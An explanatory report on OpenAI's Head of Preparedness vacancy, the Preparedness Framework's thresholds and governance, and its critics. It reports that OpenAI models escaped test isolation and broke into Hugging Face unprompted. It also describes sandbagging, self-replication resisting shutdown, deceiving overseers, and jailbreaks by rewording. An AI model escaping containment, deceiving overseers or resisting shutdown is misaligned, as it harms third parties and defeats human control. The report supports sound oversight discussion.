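# OpenAI's vacancy for a Head of Preparedness and Sam Altman's warning about model risks

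## The vacancy in brief and the terms needed to follow it

In December 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior manager to lead its work on the most serious dangers its most capable AI models might pose. The listing, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 a year plus equity, meaning a stake in the company. On 27 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised the job on the social network X, writing that models were improving quickly and were "starting to present some real challenges". *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* (Ha, 2025) quotes the first two challenges he named: the "potential impact of models on mental health", and models becoming good enough at computer security to begin finding critical vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker do serious damage.

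OpenAI posted the vacancy on 18 December 2025, according to an archived copy of *Head of Preparedness* (2025). The news site MobileSyrup reproduced the opening of Altman's post with its date, 27 December. The episode is often dated to January 2026, which is slightly too late, though coverage did continue into the new year. *OpenAI Offers Over Half a Million Dollars for New Head of Preparedness* (2026), for instance, appeared on 6 January.

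OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. According to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025), Dario Amodei, then vice president of research, left in 2020 with several colleagues, in part because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety. The next year he founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. SiliconANGLE (2025) named the company advertising the vacancy as OpenAI Group PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year and it was heading for a stock-market listing.

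The job concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do tasks as different as drafting a letter, writing software and answering a chemistry question. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable the next. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, it used the term for future models that would exceed the most advanced then available. Legislators need a more precise definition, and some recent laws define the term partly by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

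### Why a developer tests its own models

Developers train a model on a very large body of data and then have to find out what it can do, because they do not write its abilities into it one by one. Many of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that can spot a flaw in a program helps an attacker as much as it helps the owner who wants to fix it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the written policy that the new head was to carry out, describes its areas of concern as both useful and dangerous in this way: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

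For some harms, finding out after release would be too late, because many people might already be using the model. If the developer had published the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define the model), nobody could recall the copies. Experience with earlier releases is also a poor guide to a harm that has never happened, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote to the framework. Protections also take time to build. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy, in the areas it tracked, because of the models' own limitations. It expected those limitations to stop being enough soon, so it hopes tests will warn it before a model becomes dangerous.

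Other developers have made similar commitments. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared their published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly specify when testing must happen, for example during training, before deployment and after it. The law now covers part of this too, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and of the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

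The arrangement has an obvious weakness because the company examining the model also wants to sell it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluators, but only if the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

### Threat model, capability evaluation, safeguard

Suppose someone with a little computing knowledge wants to break into a company's network, lock its files and demand a ransom. Three terms describe what an AI developer can do about this person.

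A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Here the attacker is the novice, who must find an internet-facing machine with an unpatched flaw, produce code that exploits the flaw, steal passwords to reach other machines, and lock the files before anyone notices. Free tools will probably be enough to find the machine. Most novices would get stuck producing working attack code, so an AI model's help would matter there, but only to the extent that it went beyond what a search engine or a ready-made hacking kit would have supplied.

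OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Holding one company to ransom falls far short of that, so the threat model also has to explain how the harm could grow. The same AI model might coach thousands of novices at once, or attack thousands of companies without a person directing it. A model could also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI sought someone to analyze both misuse by people and loss of control over the model, and to make sure that the company's tests covered those risks.

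A capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of ability that the developer has decided beforehand to treat as dangerous. For the ransom case, testers might build a practice network with known flaws, give the model a command line and a goal, and record how far it gets over a hundred attempts. They want to find the most it can do, because a determined attacker will try to do the same. OpenAI therefore says it tests at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and keep going through a long task. It also uses a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a refusal wouldn't show whether the model could break in.

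As OpenAI acknowledges, even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw that ability out. A model that fails to break into an easy practice network is unlikely to break into a real one, but a model that succeeds may still fail against a company with alert security staff. OpenAI therefore treats some of its tests as able to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but not to establish that a model has reached it. It runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and can follow them with slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside specialists. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence, not on any single score.

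Testing a model with its refusals removed is itself dangerous. In 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

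A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm. OpenAI's job listing calls safeguards "mitigations". OpenAI can train the model to refuse the novice's request. If the novice gets round the refusal by rewording the request, monitoring software may flag the account and staff may close it. The company can also restrict the strongest hacking abilities to customers whose identity and trustworthiness it has checked. All of these safeguards fail if a thief copies the weights and runs the model somewhere else, which is why OpenAI lists security controls as a separate requirement. A model that might misbehave on its own needs different safeguards, such as cutting its internet access, limiting its passwords and permissions, and having a second AI system monitor what it does.

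Under the framework, OpenAI is to work out how to measure whether each safeguard works, for example by paying experts to try to defeat it. A safeguard can also block legitimate requests, because a company's IT staff checking their network for weaknesses will ask a model many of the same questions as a novice attacker. The job in OpenAI's advertisement for a *Data Scientist, Preparedness* includes reducing both "over-blocking", which gets in the way of legitimate users, and "under-blocking", which lets harm through.

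Each of these tasks depends on the one before. If the people writing the threat model overlook a route to harm, the testers will have no reason to test for it and nobody will build a safeguard against it. The advertised job made one person responsible for all of them.

### The bodies involved

This report refers to five bodies inside OpenAI. The descriptions of their roles come from the 2025 framework and the job listing, and some of these arrangements changed, or may have changed, during 2026.

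- The Preparedness team did the research, testing and forecasting behind the framework and reported its findings to the Safety Advisory Group.
- Safety Systems, the department in which the advertised job sat, builds evaluations, safeguards and safety frameworks for OpenAI's models.
- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do.
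- Company leadership, which means the chief executive or someone he designates, takes the final decision on releasing a model and can take it without the Safety Advisory Group.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee, whose formation OpenAI (2025) dates to May 2024, oversees leadership's safety decisions, which the board can reverse.

### Outline of events, October 2023 to December 2026

In the framework, a "High" rating means that a model could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" rating means that it could open a new route.

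- October 2023: OpenAI announces the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes a trial ("beta") version of the Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: OpenAI announces the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- July 2024: Madry takes a new role, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's latest job opening pays over half a million*.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues the second version of the framework, with a summary in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*.
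- June 2025: OpenAI sets out stronger safeguards as its models approach the High threshold for biology.
- 18 December 2025: The listing for a Head of Preparedness appears.
- 27 December 2025: Altman publicises the vacancy on X.
- February 2026: OpenAI hires Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, The Next Web reports.
- By July 2026: OpenAI's models escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face.
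- July 2026: Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, leaves the company.
- Early August 2026: OpenAI gives notice that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.
- 17 August 2026: The Next Web relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI denies having disbanded the team and names Saachi Jain as its head of safety.
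- 18 August 2026: OpenAI publishes *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, in *Path to Astra*.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a *Safety overview*.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI publishes early guidelines for safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.
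- 30 October 2026: OpenAI issues a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, listed on its *Safety* news page.
- 9 November 2026: OpenAI introduces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI describes its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the latest of its main safety publications before December.

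## October 2023 to April 2025: how the Preparedness Framework came to work

### The team and the trial framework

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, led the team until OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. The team was to test frontier models for four dangers: individually tailored persuasion; hacking; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; and the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. It was also to write a policy linking test results to protective measures. OpenAI first called this policy a Risk-Informed Development Policy and later the Preparedness Framework.

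Alongside the announcement, OpenAI ran a contest offering $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten people who could describe an unusual but plausible way of misusing them. It received hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in an important country and interfering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70% of entrants stressed that models could help with malicious persuasion, such as radicalising people online. Persuasion was the only one of the four original dangers that OpenAI later removed from the framework altogether.

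In a statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, Madry said he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and data-driven predictions (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). The trial version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), followed twelve days later. It kept the four dangers as categories, broadening the last into "model autonomy", and graded models in each as low, medium, high or critical.

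In the persuasion category, for example, a model scored low if its writing persuaded people about as well as a poor-quality article, and medium if it matched a newspaper opinion piece. A high score meant persuasion on the level of a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. A critical score meant the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI admitted that these levels were speculative. It also included a placeholder for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified.

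OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and could keep developing it only if that score was "high" or below. A model with high hacking ability could therefore still be released if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. If they only brought a "critical" model down to high, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it.

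The trial version also required the Preparedness team to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. It committed OpenAI to independent audits of the scores and, at least once a year, an emergency drill. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts "critical" hacking ability within six months. The company then stops training that model until safeguards can keep the risk at "high".

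Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the document was better than he had expected. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he also said it was vague in several places and set its critical thresholds too high.

The scoring method could also understate a model's risk. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will usually refuse the test questions too, so it gets a reassuring score even though an attacker may get round the refusal by rewording the request (a "jailbreak"). OpenAI called this way of checking safeguards flawed and dropped it when it replaced the trial version in April 2025.

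### What version 2 covers

Under version 2, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI first assesses what a model can do without safeguards, then separately assesses whether the safeguards keep the danger low enough. OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels but dropped Low and Medium because, by its account, they had played no part in the team's work in practice.

The trial version had counted the death or severe harm of "many individuals" as catastrophic. Version 2's definition of severe harm changed "many" to thousands and kept the figure for economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set the bar this high and left lesser harms to its other safety work.

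A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI must test for, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm as defined above.
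- **Net new:** without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three capabilities met all the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others into a second tier called Research Categories. These could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria, so OpenAI promises to research them but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

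OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to this tier, partly because outsiders cannot study nuclear weapons properly without classified information. The other four Research Categories concern what a model might do by itself. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than in real use, which would make the test worthless. A model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation could survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving the people in charge or planting flaws in the safeguards' code.

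Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), accepted the change for nuclear weapons but objected to the demotion of autonomy and replication because he thought models were already close to being able to replicate. He also objected to guarding only against dangers that someone can specify in advance, since a sufficiently capable model might find a way to cause harm that nobody had listed. OpenAI had at least acknowledged that possibility under the heading "unknown unknowns", which it removed in version 2.

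### The High and Critical thresholds

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "novices", people with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
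| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Without human intervention, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and executes a novel attack on a well-defended target from a general goal alone |
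| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant, measured against 2024 | The model can fully automate AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generational improvement in one fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months |

OpenAI's numerical test for self-improvement counts the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as one generation. The test requires a generation to take one fifth as long as it did in 2024, and OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also last for several months. Mowshowitz pointed out that three months at that pace would already bring three new generations, and he thought any alarm at that point would be far too late.

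OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator, meaning it confirms a change after it has happened. The superhuman researcher threshold is supposed to give the earlier warning, but it is demanding too. In the trial version, a model was already critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming on its own a way to double computing efficiency.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, by contrast, became easier to meet. The trial version required a model to find serious flaws across "all software projects", which hardly any model could ever be shown to do. Version 2 requires success in "many" well-defended critical systems. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), an analysis posted on an online forum, points out that OpenAI does not specify whether a model meets the biological threshold by enabling nearly all novices to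 make a weapon, or only one in ten thousand.

When a model reaches High in any of the three categories, OpenAI must have strong security controls. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outside users. Only cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might break through the systems meant to contain and monitor it.

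The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical in any category until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this rule would let development resume once OpenAI had written the standard down. But elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so it would also need to put them in place. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written the standard. It had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It first rated a model Critical in September 2026.

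### From test to release

Suppose OpenAI had finished training a frontier model in summer 2025, planned to sell access to it, and suspected it was unusually good at hacking.

Version 2 applies when OpenAI plans to release a frontier model to the public. It can also apply to a model that only staff will use, if that model is an agent (a system that acts through tools over many steps) and is substantially more capable than earlier models. A change to an old model, such as publishing its weights, can bring it back under review. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

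Testers would begin with automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand above which a model may have reached a dangerous level. If our model passed that score in cybersecurity, the testers would send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the result and any doubts about the test. The group could decide whether the model was High or ask for a deep dive. Suppose the group asks outside experts to try attacks with the model's help, and then judges the model High.

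Staff should already be working on safeguards by then, because OpenAI commits to starting this work once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. They list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and decide what test result would be good enough for each safeguard.

OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against a criminal user are sufficient by pointing to refusals, monitoring or restricted access. For a model acting on its own, it can make five arguments: the model can't work autonomously, it has sound values, it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, people and other AI systems are watching it closely enough to stop it, or it lacks the internet access and permissions it would need. One good argument can be enough for a given route to harm. OpenAI sets out its arguments in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and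 any weaknesses in the evidence.

The Safety Advisory Group compares this report with the Capabilities Report and considers what other companies' models already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different terms, such as limiting access to vetted security firms. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

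The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or his delegate decides and may accept any remaining risk, even against the group's advice. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so neither has to wait for its advice. Leadership appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership also controls the funding for carrying out the framework.

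The board oversees OpenAI's leadership. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would help oversee launches and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Under version 2, the board can reverse leadership's decision on our model or order a different course, but leadership does not need the board's approval before release.

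The committee's position gained some outside support in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware regulators had made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure as a business.

Version 2's decision-making rules give the Preparedness team no named role. In the trial version it had several, including the monthly report and the right to request an urgent review. A person taking the job advertised in December 2025 would therefore have no vote or veto under the framework, despite being responsible for much of the evidence in this process.

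### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

Another developer might release a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. In that case OpenAI's strictness might achieve little, since anyone wanting dangerous help could go to the other model. Version 2 allows for this in a section on "marginal risk", the risk that OpenAI's own release would add. If the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

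- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew more alarm than almost anything else in the new version. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) took it to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed.

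Two other critics of the framework were less critical of this clause. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but preferred a public promise to none. Mowshowitz thought the clause created some good incentives, because OpenAI would have to admit publicly what it was doing. He also wanted OpenAI to name the reckless company, and he wanted a trusted outsider to confirm that OpenAI's precautions were stricter.

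The third condition would prevent a race to the bottom if every company applied it honestly, because two companies cannot each have stronger safeguards than the other. But under version 2 OpenAI makes that comparison itself, and safeguards are hard to compare. One company might have better monitoring and another stricter customer checks, and each could sincerely believe it was more careful than the other.

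### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category. It explained that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. The company said it would deal with them through its Model Spec (the document setting out how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

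Some specialists found the removal of persuasion reasonable. A safety researcher unconnected to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about deception. Others were critical. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for particular people, such as children. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

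Mowshowitz made an argument about the criteria themselves. The framework excludes harms that people can notice and repair, which seem to include most propaganda. But people whom a model has thoroughly persuaded may not want to undo what it did, and may deny that anything is wrong. At the trial version's critical level, a model could sway almost anyone, including the people on whom the usual remedies depend. This seems a good reason to keep watching for such a model, even if none existed in 2025.

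Altman's post of December 2025 first named two challenges, mental health and computer security. Of these, only computer security was a Tracked Category after the change. OpenAI mentioned models' effects on emotional well-being only when explaining why it was removing persuasion, and said it would continue to study them elsewhere. The board committee had a wider brief. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune published in November 2025, that it was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

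### What the wording commits OpenAI to

Reactions to version 2 were mixed. Goldman and Kahn found experts who praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards. They also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above medium. This overstates the change because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, both versions allowed the release of a model with High capability if its safeguards reduced the danger enough. He still thought the new text was a much weaker commitment, because he doubted that the safeguards OpenAI described would be enough.

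Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned about testing and accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. The trial version had promised tests on models fine-tuned for misuse, that is, given extra training to make them better at a harmful task. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning for cases such as when OpenAI plans to publish the weights. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler also thought it was better to remove a promise than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had removed one.

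OpenAI did run such tests when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. METR (2025) reviewed how the company had tried to push the model to the High thresholds through malicious fine-tuning, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. The trial version of the framework had promised outside audits of the scores, but version 2 leaves outside testing to the company's discretion. Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because he thought the company had ignored the old promise.

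A related complaint concerned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found it three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. OpenAI's spokesperson told CyberScoop that the framework's scope is releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. SplxAI had tested a financial-advice chatbot, so its result is weak evidence about severe harm, but it does show how much ordinary misuse the framework leaves out.

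Much of the framework's wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company presented version 2 as giving that phrase stronger requirements. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never specifies how much assurance is enough. He was especially worried about misalignment, for which the framework suggests good behaviour in tests and past use as one form of evidence. A model trying to evade control could behave well almost all the time and act harmfully only occasionally, after release.

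Stein-Perlman also noticed an ambiguity that caused trouble later. In the cybersecurity entry, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for High models used on a large scale internally, but its explanation of the risk refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. He wrote in April 2025 that it wasn't clear whether a High model without that autonomy needs the safeguards.

Ten months later the question became a public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only in combination with long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown in tests, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin,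 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's interpretation seems possible, since an independent reader had already found the passage unclear, but the company had had most of a year to clarify the wording.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity raised a similar problem after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading. But he told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026) that the threshold's words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because they might require a model to show it could also find graver flaws, such as ones that give control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer the specific question and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

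The broadest criticism comes from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* classified version 2's provisions by strength, from those that only allow an action to those that encourage, request or demand it. They concluded that the framework requests some evaluations but demands none. They also compared its priorities with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT, and found that OpenAI gave no priority to evaluating 21 of them.

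Some of these criticisms are less damaging than they sound. OpenAI meant the framework to cover only the most severe harms, and it tests separately for many others, such as bias and false statements. Coggins and colleagues also support their conclusion by noting that the framework is physically only a PDF file, which is true of almost any company's policy. They argue that the framework encourages releasing models with "medium" capability, but the trial version already permitted that.

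Their analysis of who holds power is stronger. The only provision they classify as an outright refusal is the filibuster sentence, which denies the Safety Advisory Group any power to block leadership. They go too far in adding that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to check him. That was true in May 2024, but Altman had left the committee by September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion without that claim. He thinks the final decision is Altman's, and that the board's power to reverse him counts for little after its failed attempt to dismiss him in 2023.

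Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers, including OpenAI, to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. Johnston noted that companies can still choose their own commitments and change them. OpenAI rewrote its rules later in 2026.

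## July 2024 to December 2025: who led the team before the vacancy

The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed once in the team's first year and a half, and the position was then vacant for more than ten months. The public learned of the first change from a news report and of the second from a LinkedIn post.

### Madry's move and the joint leadership

In mid-July 2024 OpenAI told its staff that Aleksander Madry, who had set up the team, was moving to research on reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps. The Information, which first reported the move, said management had called it a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the company had "removed" him but that, according to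 OpenAI, he would keep working on core AI safety. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman asking how the company was meeting its public commitments on safety. This could have prompted the move only if OpenAI knew the letter was coming, although press reports mentioned the two events together.

On 23 July 2024, Altman wrote on X that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". Kaur and Biswas (2024), who reported the post for Reuters, also cited a report by The Information that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work.

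Of the two people Altman named, Candela was the one who used the title Head of Preparedness. He had joined OpenAI earlier that year to work on how people interact with AI, after ten years at Facebook, where he built up the applied machine learning team. Weng had been at OpenAI since 2018 and already ran the Safety Systems department. In August she became vice president of research and safety.

The joint arrangement lasted about four months. Weng announced on 8 November that she was leaving, and her last day was 15 November. According to *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*, she wrote that she had "extremely high confidence" in the future of the Safety Systems team. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her as head of that team, and Candela carried on at Preparedness without her.

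### When the gap began

Accounts differ on when Candela stopped leading the team. On 14 April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier, writing code for a team that works on healthcare uses of AI, which puts his departure at about 24 March. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published the day after his post, notes that he was already listed on his profile as the former head. Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness* says he moved directly from Preparedness to recruiting in July 2025. In an interview for OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), Candela himself recalled "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024.

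These dates can be reconciled if Candela's internship began in late March, which is the best estimate. It lasted three months, so it would have ended in late June, shortly before he appeared in public as head of recruiting. Engadget seems to have used the date of that last step for the whole change. Candela first thought of becoming an intern at the end of 2024, but he started later. His interviewer recalled meeting him in February 2025 and spoke as if he had still been on the Preparedness team then.

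By that dating, the job had been empty for almost nine months when OpenAI advertised it on 18 December 2025. It stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

Some coverage of the advertisement made the gap look much longer. Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, so a reader could think nobody had held the job for 17 months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) did mention Candela, and said his move left the role without a "dedicated permanent head".

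### Who did the work in the meantime

In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had reorganised its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group now handled "all governance". Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years and, according to the spokesperson, was responsible for judging which safeguards were necessary. She had led the group for about two months, so she must have started before Candela left. Several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work, including testing and the building of safeguards. Candela had helped prepare version 2 of the framework and would "probably" stay involved in some way.

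Madry had announced plans for the group in December 2023, and it was part of the trial framework that OpenAI published that month. Under that framework, one team with a named head gathered the evidence, and the group, which was separate from that team, judged it. The reorganisation kept the group but split the work of gathering evidence among teams that did not share a head of Preparedness.

Heidecke probably did much of the coordinating. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the company's preparedness evaluations among his responsibilities, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025) confirms that he was head of Safety Systems in April 2025. Under version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group oversees the policy "in partnership with the safety organization leader", presumably Heidecke. He also spoke for the company on questions that a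 head of Preparedness would normally have answered. For example, in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he predicted that some successors to o3 would reach the High threshold for biology.

In March 2025, at about the time Candela left, OpenAI expanded the role of its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and gave him the task of advancing both capability and safety (OpenAI, *Leadership updates*, 2025).

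### The other safety teams

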